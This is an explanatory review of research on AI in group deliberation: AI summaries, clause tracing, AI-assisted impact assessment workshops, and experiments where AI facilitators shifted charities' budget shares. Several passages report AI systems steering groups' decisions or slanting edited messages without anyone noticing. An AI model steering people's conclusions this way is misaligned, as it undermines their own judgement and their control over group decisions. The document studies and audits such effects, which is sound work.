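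A slanted summary has a more direct effect. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw an AI summary above or among their search results moved towards its position on public issues, and moved further when it was at the top of the page. The slant can be unintended. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, a 2026 study by Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues found that LLMs editing people's posts on contested topics systematically changed the direction of their messages. In group discussions, summaries can also turn outlying proposals into anchors. But AI summaries can also help discussion. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) found that the summaries raised the quality of people's comments.

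Tessler and colleagues looked for this kind of influence in their assembly. Groups whose statements leaned further towards one side were not clearly more likely to move that way. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test compares groups with each other, so it would miss a slant that affected all of them equally.

A Finnish experiment should provide better evidence. In April 2026, 470 students at the University of Turku met online in 86 small groups to advise the university on AI in its courses. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?* (Jäske, Kulha and colleagues) describes the design, which separately varies whether groups use AI to learn about the topic and whether they use it to combine their viewpoints, so it should show which use affects people's knowledge, attitudes and trust. The final report, *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* (Kulha, Leino and colleagues,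 2026), leaves the effects of the AI for a later publication. Students rated the fairness of the drafting 8.4 out of 10 on average across all the groups, so the rating can't show whether AI helped.

The organizers condensed the students' 258 recommendations into six messages but also gave the university all 258 in their original wording, a precaution any group could copy.

### Tracing each clause to the people behind it

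Original comments are less useful when there are too many to read. In a framework published in May 2026, Zaghouani proposes linking every clause of a joint statement to the contributions behind it. Software splits the statement into short clauses and measures how similar each one is to each contribution. It then removes a clause's likely source and has the AI write the statement again. If the clause changes or disappears, that contribution probably helped to produce it. Participants could look up what their own comment influenced, or ask why a clause is there.

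The removal test works badly for common opinions. If 40 patients mention the buses, removing one patient's comment changes nothing, even though the 40 comments together are the reason for the clause about buses. The test should work better for a point that only one person made.

Zaghouani also defines measures of what a statement leaves out. *Coverage* is how closely the best-matching clause fits each theme in the contributions, averaged over all themes. *Erasure* applies only to objections that someone has marked as important. It is the sum of each objection's importance multiplied by one minus its similarity to the closest clause.

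Suppose the summary of the 50 patients' comments matches 49 of them perfectly, and the phrase "concerns about access" matches the ramp comment at 0.4. If themes count in proportion to their size, coverage is (49 × 1 + 0.4)/50, or 0.988, which looks excellent. If someone has given the ramp comment an importance of 1, its erasure is 1 × (1 − 0.4), or 0.6, which is a clear warning. Rewriting the summary to mention the icy ramp might raise the match to 0.9 and cut the erasure to 0.1. But the loss shows up in the erasure score only because a person first recognized that the comment mattered. Similarity is also a crude test, because "the ramp is safe in winter" would closely match a comment saying the ramp is not safe in winter.

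Zaghouani's example is a discussion of urban transport among 200 people, 12 of whom want better disability access. The draft promises "inclusive design" but does not mention wheelchair-accessible vehicles, and the software flags the poor match. One of the 12 challenges the clause and picks a better wording from several that the AI offers. If the challenge failed, the framework would let participants force the group to reconsider, but Zaghouani suggests requiring 20% of participants to do so, which would be 40 people rather than 12. A group that adopts these rules should let a much smaller number block a clause that misstates their position.

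Nobody has yet tested the framework, and Zaghouani presents it as a plan for experiments. People may also be less candid if others can trace a clause back to them. A California bill would add protections for personal information collected by the Engaged California programme, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. On the clinic committee, the patient should decide whether the record links the point about the ramp to its source.

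### Correcting and ratifying the text

A small group can do most of this without special software if it reads the draft before anyone leaves. The chair puts the text on a screen, and each member finds their own main point and says whether the wording is right. Members should also write down the most important omission, since someone with little power may just nod if the chair asks whether everyone is happy. Ten minutes is usually enough for a page. If the draft arrives by email a week later, few people will check it, and those who do can no longer ask the others what they meant. For large consultations, Weinberg recommends showing people how the AI categorized their comments and letting them flag mistakes.

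Editing a joint statement won't resolve every disagreement. People who still object should be able to add a short minority statement to the same document, in their own words. An AI can check the spelling but should not reword the statement. In a large group, organizers can also publish several statements instead of one. *Habermolt* describes work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents opinions in proportion to their support. This approach would help a minority that makes up a fifth of the group get one statement out of five, but one patient in 50 would still need a minority statement.

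In the last step, ratification, the people themselves accept, amend or reject the text. If they vote only once on a polished page, they can easily accept a weak clause along with the good ones, so they should vote on each clause first. Citizens' assemblies already do something similar with their recommendations. According to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026), they often forward only those that more than 75% of members support.

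The group then needs a final vote on the whole text, because each clause can pass even if people don't want the statement as a whole. If each of five clauses passes with 80% support, a different fifth of the group may have opposed each one, in which case every member voted against one clause.

The clinic committee might vote on three clauses: it prefers site B, its reasons are the buses and the rent, and it will sign the lease only after the owner makes the entrance safe in winter. If the owner refuses to fix the ramp, the committee has to meet again, because its members never agreed to site B without that condition.

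## A worked case of AI-assisted impact assessment

Suppose the clinic opens, and its managers return to their plan for an AI that reads appointment requests and decides which patients the clinic sees first. Before buying it, they could do an AI impact assessment, a structured process for identifying a system's benefits, its risks and ways to reduce those risks (mitigations). The team must come up with ideas, sort them and agree on what to do, and AI can support or replace people's work at each step.

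*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) follows teams through the whole process. The researchers ran 15 in-person workshops with 82 people recruited in Cambridge, Oxford and London. They used five workshops to design an AI tool and ten to test it.

### Three stages and two methods

Every team went through three stages. In the *ideate* stage, people listed possible impacts without judging them. In the *converge* stage, they colour-coded each impact as positive, negative or neutral, added related ones and grouped them. In the *decide* stage, they proposed mitigations for the risks. Each risk had to be specific enough for a developer to act on, such as "sycophantic relationships with the companion" rather than "mental health".

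Govers and colleagues considered 30 structured brainstorming methods and chose two that companies already use to assess risks. The Futures Wheel works outwards from an AI system to its effects on society, while Empathy Mapping looks at the system through one person's life. For comparison, some teams used neither and started with a blank canvas.

A team using the Futures Wheel writes a trend in the middle of a board, such as "Chatbot companions will become mainstream", and asks what would happen next. The answers form the first ring. The team then asks the same question about each answer to fill a second ring, and again to fill a third. One chain might run:

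1. Lonely people talk to a chatbot every evening.
2. They phone their friends less often.
3. Local clubs lose members and close.

The team might colour the first of these as a benefit and the other two as risks. As a mitigation, the chatbot could encourage its users to keep up with friends. Even for a risk as broad as the closure of clubs, the mitigation has to be something the company, officials or users could do.

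An impact joins the first ring only if everyone agrees that it is plausible. This keeps out irrelevant ideas, but it also lets colleagues overrule the one member who has seen the impact happen. Distant effects are also hard to judge. Raters scored the plausibility of the chatbot risks at an average of 3.69 out of 5 in the first ring and 3.32 in the third. A low score in the third ring is a reason to look for evidence rather than delete the idea.

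Empathy Mapping starts with a person who would use the system or feel its effects. The team imagines what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. Govers and colleagues had each team map two people, one whom members found easy to relate to and one whom they did not. For a widower of 74 who lives alone, a map might read:

| Heading | The widower and his chatbot companion |
|---|---|
| Sees | Advertisements promising company at any hour |
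| Says | "It's only a bit of fun" |
| Does | Talks to the chatbot until two in the morning |
| Hears | His daughter's complaint that he no longer calls |
| Thinks | It understands him better than his family does |
| Feels | Bereaved when an update changes its voice |

The last row suggests that a routine update can take away something a user depends on, a risk that a list of technical failures could easily leave out. The company could warn users in advance and let them keep the old voice for a while. But the team invented this widower, so the map has the same weakness as a persona written by an LLM, and a real user should have the chance to correct the map.

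### From volunteering ideas to waiting for requests

The five design workshops involved 28 people. In the first two, 12 people assessed a chatbot companion without AI and then described the help they would have liked. They wanted an AI that would contribute ideas as an extra team member, refine existing ideas and group similar notes. The researchers built these functions into Miro, an online whiteboard, using GPT-4.1. Every five to seven minutes, the AI posted a note that began "I have an idea".

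In the next three workshops, 16 people tried the tool, and many found the unprompted ideas intrusive. Discussion stopped while everyone read the long notes. One participant called the AI patronising because it seemed to assume the team could not think for itself. People had asked for an AI teammate but disliked having one, so asking a group what it wants from AI is a poor substitute for a trial.

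The redesigned tool responded only when the team asked. It could name a neglected area in three to five words, write a short description of a risk, benefit or mitigation, or sort notes into groups. It could also search for real cases related to a risk, mainly in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Participants found these cases, such as romance frauds involving relationship chatbots, useful because they made risks concrete. The tool showed only the buttons relevant to the current stage and marked every AI-written note with a symbol.

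Even hints and grouping can steer a team. The tool's published instructions list ten areas that a hint might cover, including malicious hackers and international governance, but not loneliness or grief, which matter more for a chatbot companion than for most AI systems. Under the same instructions, groups should be balanced and contain 3–15 risks each, so a risk unlike any other has to go in a group where it may not belong. At the clinic, the icy ramp could again be grouped under "access" and overlooked.

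The AI can also drop notes entirely when it groups them. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) compared lists of mitigations that LLMs had extracted from documents with lists made by people, and found that the LLMs sometimes invented, merged or omitted items. A team can check for lost notes by counting them before and after the AI sorts them.

### What the evaluation found

The ten evaluation workshops involved 54 people in ten teams. Six teams assessed the chatbot companion, and four assessed a medical AI that monitors kidney patients and helps allocate transplants. Half the teams in each set had the redesigned tool. Five raters from a pool of 90 then scored each impact. Everyone in the pool worked in law or AI engineering and used AI at least three times a week.

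| | Chatbot, no AI | Chatbot, with AI | Kidney, no AI | Kidney, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams (people) | 3 (14) | 3 (15) | 2 (11) | 2 (14) |
| Benefits listed | 29 | 68 | 27 | 33 |
| Risks listed | 80 | 96 | 42 | 46 |
| Mitigations listed | 54 | 78 | 29 | 59 |
| All impacts | 163 | 242 | 98 | 138 |
| Plausibility of risks (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.70 |
| Severity of risks (1–5) | 3.30 | 3.56 | 3.53 | 3.51 |
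| Effectiveness of mitigations (1–5) | 3.40 | 3.67 | 3.68 | 3.85 |
| Uniqueness of benefits (1–3) | 1.88 | 1.99 | 2.09 | 1.90 |
| Uniqueness of risks (1–3) | 1.87 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 1.96 |

"Uniqueness" here means how specific an impact is to the system under assessment. "It makes mistakes" would score low because it applies to almost any AI.

For the chatbot, teams with AI listed 48% more impacts. Raters found these impacts more plausible, more likely and easier to engage with, but generally no more unique or imaginative. They listed more than twice as many benefits but only 20% more risks, even though the exercise is meant to prevent harm.

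For the kidney system, AI made little difference to quality. With AI, risks were more specific to the system and mitigations were slightly more effective, but benefits were less specific. Govers and colleagues conclude that quality was at least equal with AI, which overlooks the less specific benefits.

On five-point scales, people who assessed the chatbot with AI also reported more control afterwards than people without it (2.89 compared with 2.04), more confidence in assessing risks (3.80 and 3.03) and less anxiety (1.77 and 2.47). They were more comfortable using the chatbot or recommending it to a friend or relative (2.74 and 1.97). Govers and colleagues count these as improvements. More confidence may help people take on the work, but an assessment is not necessarily better because it leaves people more comfortable with the product. The long lists of benefits may have reassured them.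 In the kidney teams, none of these ratings differed significantly with AI, though written feedback suggested that some people who used it also felt less anxious and more confident.

Teams used the AI least in the ideate stage, when many wanted to develop their own ideas first. They turned to it mostly when they ran out of ideas or time. One participant noticed that people became less critical of the AI's suggestions under time pressure.

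Fewer than 25% of the ideas came directly from the AI. The teams that used it listed 380 impacts, so people must have written at least 285 of them, or 9.8 each. People in the other teams wrote 261, or 10.4 each. The AI therefore doesn't seem to have replaced many ideas that people would have written. But the 25% figure leaves out ideas that people wrote after reading a hint, so it is a poor measure of the AI's influence. People's ideas were more often about long-term effects on society, while the AI's were mostly about what the model itself might get wrong.

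### Why the evidence is weaker than it looks

Although the raters scored hundreds of impacts, the study had only ten teams. The chatbot teams covered three methods and the kidney teams covered two, each with and without AI, so there was only one team for each combination. A single well-informed or talkative member can shape everything on a board, and the design cannot separate that member's effect from the AI's.

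As a rough calculation, suppose AI made no difference, and in each pair of teams using the same method, either team was equally likely to do better. The AI team would still win all three chatbot comparisons one time in eight, and both kidney comparisons one time in four. Many of the published differences have p-values below 0.001, but these were calculated from ratings of individual ideas, many of which came from the same few conversations.

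One of the headline figures also seems to be wrong. Govers and colleagues report that AI helped the kidney teams produce 22% more impacts, but their table shows totals of 138 with AI and 98 without, which is 41% more. The 22% matches only the increase in benefits, from 27 to 33. The 41% is also misleading, because the teams with AI had 14 members and the teams without it had 11. Per person, the increase was about 11%. Three quarters of the extra impacts were mitigations.

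The participants were not selected for experience of loneliness or kidney disease. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and most knew AI well. Their listed backgrounds show no one from health or the life sciences on either AI-assisted kidney team. The raters worked in law or AI engineering, so a risk that a transplant nurse would recognize at once could have looked implausible to them.

Govers and colleagues suggest that AI amplifies the expertise a group already has, which would explain why it helped more in assessing a familiar chatbot than in assessing kidney allocation. This is reasonable, but they had no team of kidney specialists to test it on. The choice of model could also explain the difference. GPT-4.1 is now well behind the best available models, and a newer one would probably be better at suggesting medical risks.

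The instructions also limited what teams could find. Participants had to imagine they worked for the company and look for problems its developers could realistically address. That is a sensible way to make a product safer, but a patient might first ask whether an AI should help allocate kidneys at all.

### Whether the AI should wait to be asked

Govers and colleagues conclude that AI works better when people request its help than when it offers help unprompted. The complaints in the design workshops support this, but the evaluation compared the redesigned tool with using no AI, not with the original tool. The redesign also shortened the AI's notes and simplified the screen, and either change might have made the tool less annoying.

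An AI that contributes without being asked can improve a group's judgement. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) asked groups of four or five baseball fans to predict the results of 34 games. Each discussion lasted four and a half minutes. In half of the discussions, an AI called Scout watched for doubts, gaps and false claims, searched the web and posted short facts with their sources. It waited longer to post when the need was less urgent.

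With Scout, groups picked the winner 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% without it, and their average error fell by 25%. Scout made no clear difference to their predictions of the total number of runs. It sent 18% of the messages in its groups, yet people wrote as often as they did without it. Three of the four authors work for Unanimous AI, a company that develops such agents, so the result needs repeating elsewhere. Still, this experiment had many more comparisons than the impact-assessment study, and each group worked both with and without the AI.

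The findings probably differ because Scout volunteered facts, while the AI in the design workshops volunteered ideas. A group predicting a game has little reason to mind being told a pitcher's recent record. But a team assessing risks learns about the system by working out what could go wrong, and it learns less if an AI supplies the answer. Wang and colleagues also found that people welcome useful facts. In their chat study, participants said a message should not appear at all in only 44 of 1,091 judgements. However, participants had written the messages themselves, so messages from an AI would probably be less welcome.

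People differ in how much they mind unrequested ideas. In *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026), one writer felt "my territory was invaded" when the AI suggested themes, but liked its suggestions for phrasing. Writers' sense of owning their text did not fall, perhaps because they found it easy to reject suggestions they had not asked for. Programmers in *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026) were far more likely to adopt suggestions they had requested. They also found an AI shared by both partners less disruptive than a separate one for each.

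Waiting to be asked also has a drawback, because a team cannot ask about a gap it hasn't noticed. If nobody at the clinic thinks of patients who send requests through a relative, nobody will ask the AI about them. Requested help can also influence people without their noticing. The pairs that Johnson and colleagues studied often missed the AI's persuasion in private consultations because it sounded like agreement with their own ideas.

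*Jarvis* is a spoken agent that reads a shared document and speaks only when the group misses or misstates a fact. It first gives people a chance to correct themselves, then shows its source on screen. An impact-assessment team could adopt a similar compromise, letting its AI volunteer corrections but suggest risks and mitigations only when asked.

### Tools for people working alone

Most AI tools for impact assessment serve one person working alone. Govers and colleagues reviewed eight and found that none supported discussion within a team. AHA!, for example, writes examples of how a system could harm different people, and Farsight shows developers reports of past incidents related to the application they are building.

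Privy, a tool for assessing privacy risks, is backed by better evidence than the team tool. In *PRIVY*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 AI practitioners who were not privacy experts to each assess one of two products, one of them an assistant that summarizes online meetings. Half used a version of Privy with an LLM, and half followed the same steps in a document template. The LLM suggested uses, misuses and privacy risks. For mitigations, it provided only questions, such as how users could limit or delete the data a product collects, and participants had to work out the answers themselves.

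Thirteen privacy experts scored the reports without knowing which version had produced them. On six-point scales, they rated the LLM group's risks 5.09 for relevance and its mitigation plans 4.42 for practicality, compared with 4.06 and 3.42 for the template group. Each version produced 12 separate reports, so one unusual person affects these results less than one unusual team affects the workshop results. But participants could copy the AI's risks unchanged, so a better report does not prove that its author understood the product better.

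Some participants saw this danger. One wrote down ideas before opening the AI's suggestions, and another warned that less experienced colleagues might simply accept the suggestions. Working alone also has limits that a better model would not remove. One participant wanted to share the assessment with teammates and a lawyer, and another said that management would decide what to do about the risks in any case.

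Other tools draw on past failures. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that ranks 2,034 AI incidents by their relevance to a new product. It compares eight features, such as the target users and the setting, along with the wording of the descriptions, so it can find cases from other industries. The clinic might learn from a recruitment tool that marked down short answers, because the clinic's AI could do the same to patients who write little.

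In automated comparisons, an LLM judge preferred RiskLens's choices to those of a generic alternative 86.2% of the time. Since an LLM had also labelled the examples used to train the system, this mostly shows that the system learned to match LLM judgments of relevance. Twenty-one people then tried the system, with no comparison group. They pointed out considerations it had missed, and the researchers added 13 features, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards.

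The clearest warning about AI taking over comes from auditing, in which people test a finished system for failures. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 students try to make a shopping chatbot misbehave, for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 without. With help, the average success rate of their attempts rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and they tried a wider range of tactics.

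The AI widened the students' search and also did much of their judging for them. It assessed each conversation and drafted a report on it, and students submitted 150 of the 160 drafts unchanged. It flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, although the researchers counted only 51 as successful attacks. In 96% of the flagged exchanges, the student recorded the same type of failure as the AI. Some students also noticed that their own prompts began to resemble the AI's suggestions after they had seen a few.

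Paper forms can steer people too. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) had 38 students work in teams on one of three existing questionnaires, without AI help. Afterwards, five students who had used Microsoft's form listed stereotyping among their main concerns, and nobody else did. Several who had used a US government form worried about children. Each form had specifically asked about that subject. This is a reason for teams to list their own concerns before opening any form or tool.

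### A run sheet for 105 minutes

The workshops lasted 105 minutes, which is enough for a first assessment of one system. The plan below applies lessons from the workshops to the clinic's appointment AI, but nobody has tested the whole plan. It assumes a team of four to seven people (the size Govers and colleagues aimed for), at least two of them patients. Before the team meets, the clinic should hear from more patients in separate community sessions. One person operates the AI when the team asks, and every note it writes is marked as AI-written.

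| Minutes | What people do | What the AI may do | When lived experience is heard | Sign that the AI is taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10: prepare | Read one page about the system and ask questions | Nothing | Staff read out patients' concerns from the community sessions | Nobody can explain the system without an AI summary |
| 10–20: write alone | List benefits and risks in silence | Nothing | Patients share their notes first | Several notes contain the same polished phrases |
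| 20–50: ideate | Build a Futures Wheel, then map one patient who is not in the room | Correct a fact, with a source, or give a short hint if the team is stuck and asks | Patients correct the map, and can add an impact to the wheel without unanimous agreement | The team asks for a hint before trying, or every new note follows the last hint |
| 50–70: converge | Colour and group the notes, then choose the most serious risks | Suggest groups and find past incidents | Patients check that their points are still visible, and can keep a note in a group of its own | Nobody moves a note or opens an incident's source |
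| 70–95: decide | Propose mitigations, including not using the system | Ask questions and, from minute 80, suggest a mitigation for any serious risk without one | Patients say whether each mitigation would work for them | Suggestions go in unedited, or agreement speeds up as time runs out |
| 95–105: ratify | Vote on each serious risk and its mitigation, and name who will act | Type what people dictate | Patients speak first, and can add an objection in their own words | The person responsible for a mitigation cannot explain it without reading it |

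The AI stays off for the first 20 minutes so that people form their own judgements. In the decide stage, it gives its suggestions 15 minutes before the vote so that people have time to question them.

Suppose one patient writes that they would describe chest pain as "feeling tired" in English, their third language. The AI groups this note with others under "language barriers". The patient moves it to a new group called "misses an emergency", which the team then ranks as the most serious risk. When someone proposes translating the request form, the patient replies that this would help, but that people also play down their symptoms in their first language. The team decides that a nurse must read every request the system ranks as low priority, and that the clinic will buy the system only if it can spare a nurse to do this.

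The signs in the last column are reasons to check, but they don't prove there is a problem, since a team may leave a suggestion unedited because it is right. When a sign appears, the operator can hide the AI's notes for five minutes while members explain the point in their own words. If nobody can, the team adds the point to a list of open questions instead of the assessment. If the meeting runs late, the team should drop the empathy map before it cuts the time for patients to check the groups and mitigations.

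## Checking who shaped the decision

Suppose the clinic committee chooses a site in a meeting with an AI facilitator. The AI could have steered them even if nobody felt pushed and all three members would use it again. Steering is any change in a group's decision caused by the AI's part in the discussion, whether or not anyone intended it. The members cannot detect it by thinking back over the meeting, because they don't know what they would have decided without the AI. Researchers can test for it by comparing the decisions of many groups that meet with and without the AI.

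### Dividing $7,200 among charities

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind report two experiments with 879 participants. Groups of three divided a real $7,200 among nine charities. Each group held three discussions, on a different three charities each time. Members split a budget privately, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then privately split it again. The average of their final splits became the group's allocation. Groups whose members agreed more had more weight in the payout, so members had a reason to seek agreement.

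The first experiment (68 groups) compared GPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash as facilitators. The second (225 groups) used only Gemini. Each group in the second experiment had three discussions in random order: one without AI, one with a facilitator that summarized members' views, and one with a "principles-based" facilitator that looked for problems such as uneven participation or hasty agreement. Both facilitators had instructions to stay neutral and introduce no ideas of their own.

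To measure consensus, the researchers used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (average squared difference between members on the same charity) / (average squared difference between all the numbers in the group's splits)

They then converted alpha to a score of (300α + 100)/4, with limits of 0 and 100. Suppose three members split their budgets 60/20/20, 50/30/20 and 40/40/20. On the first charity they differ by 10, 10 and 20 points, so the average squared difference is 200. It is also 200 on the second charity and 0 on the third, so the average across the three charities is 133. The average squared difference between all pairs of the nine numbers is 450. Alpha is therefore 1 − 133/450, or 0.70, and the group scores 78.

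The score depends only on how closely members agree, so a group that unanimously gives a charity nothing and a group that unanimously gives it everything both score 100.

### Agreement barely changed, but the money moved

In the second experiment, discussion raised the consensus score by an average of 28.9 points without AI, 31.8 with the summarizing facilitator and 26.4 with the principles-based one. Neither facilitator made a statistically significant difference. At least half of the discussions without AI ended in perfect agreement, which left little room to raise the score further. The members also had the same information and few conflicting interests, so a more divided committee might benefit more from a facilitator.

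The allocations did change. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based facilitator than without AI, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. On a budget of $1 million, 5.5 points would be $55,000.

Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators shifted money by repeating members' proposals. A split that only one person has suggested can become an anchor for everyone else when an AI restates it. In one discussion, a member proposed giving two animal charities 40% each and an orphans' charity 20%. Another had given the animal charities 50% each and the orphans nothing, but said they "can definitely change". The AI mentioned the 50/50/0 split in each of its next five messages and asked members one by one whether they were comfortable with it. Within a minute and a half, all three had accepted it. They might have agreed on this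 split anyway, since all three liked animals and the AI had also asked whether anyone wanted to argue for the orphans.

The evidence for steering is suggestive but not conclusive. The researchers designed the study to test consensus, and their analysis of individual charities was exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators allow 18 comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction would lower the usual 5% threshold to about 0.28%. The results for the Global Fund for Women meet that threshold, with p-values below 0.1%. But the three members of a group give nearly identical answers just after agreeing on a split, so a test that treats them as separate observations would overstate the evidence.

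The shift is more certain than its proposed cause. If repeating outlying proposals was the main cause, the summarizing facilitator should have had the larger effect, but the principles-based one did. That facilitator mostly asked questions, and its most common move was to check whether an apparent agreement was real. Having to justify a split might also move money towards causes that are easy to defend in a sentence. Researchers could separate these explanations by letting the AI repeat members' numbers in some groups but not in others.

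Human facilitators can shift decisions too. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, had 107 university students discuss their own course requirements in groups of about five and then hold a binding vote. The researchers randomly assigned moderators to stay neutral or to argue for one option. With neutral moderators, 17% of students voted to write a final paper. Support for the paper was 20.5 percentage points higher when moderators argued for it, and support for the more popular alternative was 14 points higher when they argued for that instead.

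These effects look much larger than the AI's, but the moderators took sides openly, and votes are not comparable with shares of a budget. Spada and Vreeland also describe a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe where differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in groups' conclusions. A committee that replaces its AI with a person should therefore also check how much that person influences its decisions.

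### How much human speech the AI displaced

The charity experiments also recorded how much everyone wrote. These are the averages for a five-minute discussion in the second experiment, with the human share worked out from the word counts:

| | No AI | Summarizing facilitator | Principles-based facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human turns | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Human words | 134.4 | 128.4 | 132.4 |
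| AI words | 0 | 186.1 | 119.9 |
| Human share of all words | 100% | 41% | 52% |
| Inequality of human turns (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

Almost all of the large drop in the human share comes from words the AI added. People wrote only six fewer words with the summarizing facilitator and two fewer with the principles-based one. The change in how much people wrote is a better measure of displacement. By that measure, the loss was about one turn in 15, and the published standard errors are large enough that even this could be due to chance.

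The AIs may have displaced more human writing in the first experiment, where they had much shorter instructions. With GPT-5 mini, people wrote 99.5 of the 678.4 words in an average discussion, or 15%. They wrote 26% fewer words than people without AI in the second experiment, although the participants were different. Someone reading at 240 words a minute would have needed almost two and a half of the five minutes to read the AI's messages. Even so, participants preferred GPT-5 mini and Gemini to Claude Haiku, which wrote the least.

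A person who writes little of a group's text can still shape many of its decisions. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) traced who did what when one scientist directed a team of AI agents through three experiments. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but made 31–38% of the decisions. When someone other than the proposer decided whether to adopt an idea, it was the scientist 51–55% of the time.

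But committee members have to convince other people, while the scientist and the people who made advertisements with an AI did not. If the patient on the clinic committee says half as much as before, the others may never learn about the ramp, no matter how the patient votes. A fall in people's share of the words is therefore a reason to check whether they said less and whether they had time to read and think.

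The AI probably says more than it needs to. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) showed experts and six open-source LLMs short excerpts from discussions and asked whether a facilitator should step in. The LLMs favored stepping in much more often than the experts, who usually preferred to stay out. In the second charity experiment, both facilitators posted about four messages in five minutes, even though the instructions told the AI to speak rarely.

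### Feeling included and being included

Participants in the second charity experiment tended to prefer AI facilitation, and many gave inclusion as a reason. The researchers counted 90 such comments about the summarizing facilitator and 106 about the principles-based one. One person wrote that the AI "made sure everyone was heard". But turns were about as unequal with AI as without it. In both cases, a typical member took about one and a half turns more or fewer than the group's average of five (a variance of about 2.2).

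Right after each discussion, participants also rated how heard they had felt. The average was 4.5 out of 5 without AI and 4.4 with either facilitator. People praised the AI for inclusion when they later compared the discussions, but on average they had not felt more heard with it at the time.

The preference for AI may be weaker than it sounds, because two of the three discussions included it. If participants had picked one at random, about 33% would have chosen the discussion without AI. Among people who preferred that discussion, the researchers counted 239 comments saying that the group already agreed. If each comment came from a different person, at least 35% of participants preferred to have no AI.

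Parisi and colleagues call the gap between praise and participation an "illusion of inclusion". The phrase may be too strong, because taking more turns is only one way to be included. A facilitator that accurately restates a quiet member's point could give the point more influence, even if that member never speaks again. The experiment did not measure whether this happened.

People can also feel less included when participation has not changed. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two studies of ArgumentBot. The bot had no detectable effect on how evenly people commented, but participants in the second study felt they had less opportunity to take part. An organizer who relied only on surveys would have rated the charity facilitators well and ArgumentBot poorly, although neither clearly changed who took part.

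Transcript measures can disagree as well. Choi and Nixon (2026), in *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction*, scored inequality of participation in teams that ranked survival items, from 0 (perfectly equal) to 1 (one member does everything). All-human teams scored 0.28 and teams with an AI teammate scored 0.20 when turns were counted, which was not a significant difference. When words were counted, the scores were 0.39 and 0.64. Both measures include the AI as a member, so the 0.64 mostly reflects its long messages. An organizer should count both turns and words, and calculate inequality among the humans alone.

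### Why a few meetings cannot reveal steering

A shift of 5.5 points is too small to notice in one meeting, because groups differ for many other reasons. The charity study planned its size with this formula:

G = (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

G is the number of groups, rounded up. The effect size, d, is the average difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of that difference across groups. The value of z₁ depends on how strictly the researchers guard against false alarms, and z₂ depends on the chance they want of detecting a real effect.

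For the second experiment, the researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.19, which makes z₂ 0.84. They planned two comparisons against the no-AI condition, so they halved the 5% threshold to 2.5%, which makes z₁ 2.24. The calculation is (2.24 + 0.84)² / 0.19², or about 264 groups. They recruited enough people for 265 groups but excluded any that lost a member, which left 225. With 225 groups, the smallest effect they had an 80% chance of detecting rose from 0.19 to 0.21.

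These numbers were for consensus, which the researchers could compare within the same group. Steering is harder to detect. The design suggests that each group discussed each charity only once. If so, only about 75 groups discussed the Global Fund for Women under each condition, and no group discussed it under more than one.

Suppose an organization wants to test its own AI. It runs pairs of similar meetings, one with the AI and one without, and records what share of a budget each meeting gives to the same option. If the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 15 points, a steering effect of 5.5 points is an effect size of 0.37. With a single comparison at the usual 5% threshold, z₁ is 1.96, and the formula gives 59 pairs, or 118 meetings. A committee that meets monthly would need almost ten years.

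After one year it would have six pairs of meetings, enough to detect only a shift of about 17 points or more, which is three times the largest shift in the charity study. This estimate is optimistic, because the formula is less accurate for small samples and a real committee rarely makes the same decision twice. So six pairs without an obvious shift are very weak evidence that the AI is neutral.

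Companies that sell AI facilitators, and public bodies that run hundreds of discussion groups, can do these tests properly. They should, because a small shift repeated across a thousand committees could redirect a lot of money without any committee noticing. Small organizations could pool their records to do the same. A single committee is more likely to find the AI's influence by tracing how its members reached one decision.

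### An audit the group can do itself

The audit below combines six checks. Nobody has tested them together, and the conditions for rerunning a decision are judgements that a group should adjust to the stakes. In a rerun, members discuss the affected point again without the AI, with the original facts in front of them, and then vote again.

| Check | What to do | What it misses | Rerun if |
|---|---|---|---|
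| Votes before and after | Compare members' private choices before they saw any AI output with their final votes | Influence that stopped people from changing their minds | The result changed and those who switched cannot name a fact or argument that persuaded them |
| Origin of each item | Find who first raised each option, figure and condition in the decision | Ideas that a person voiced after an AI hint or a private chat | A decisive item came from the AI and nobody checked it, or the AI misreported a member |
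| Points taken up | Mark each member's main points as adopted, answered or dropped | Points that nobody dared to raise | The group never answered a point that would change the decision if true |
| Rejected AI suggestions | Count what members accepted, edited and rejected, and note why | Options the AI never suggested | Members accepted everything, and a closer look at a few items finds a serious mistake |
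| Unaided defence | Ask each member to explain the decision, and the best objection to it, without AI or notes | Convincing reasons that people invent afterwards | Most members cannot do it, or their reasons contradict the facts |
| Parallel groups | Give the same question and facts to a group without AI, or with another model | Small shifts, and biases that different models share | The groups disagree, and the transcripts link the difference to something the AI did |

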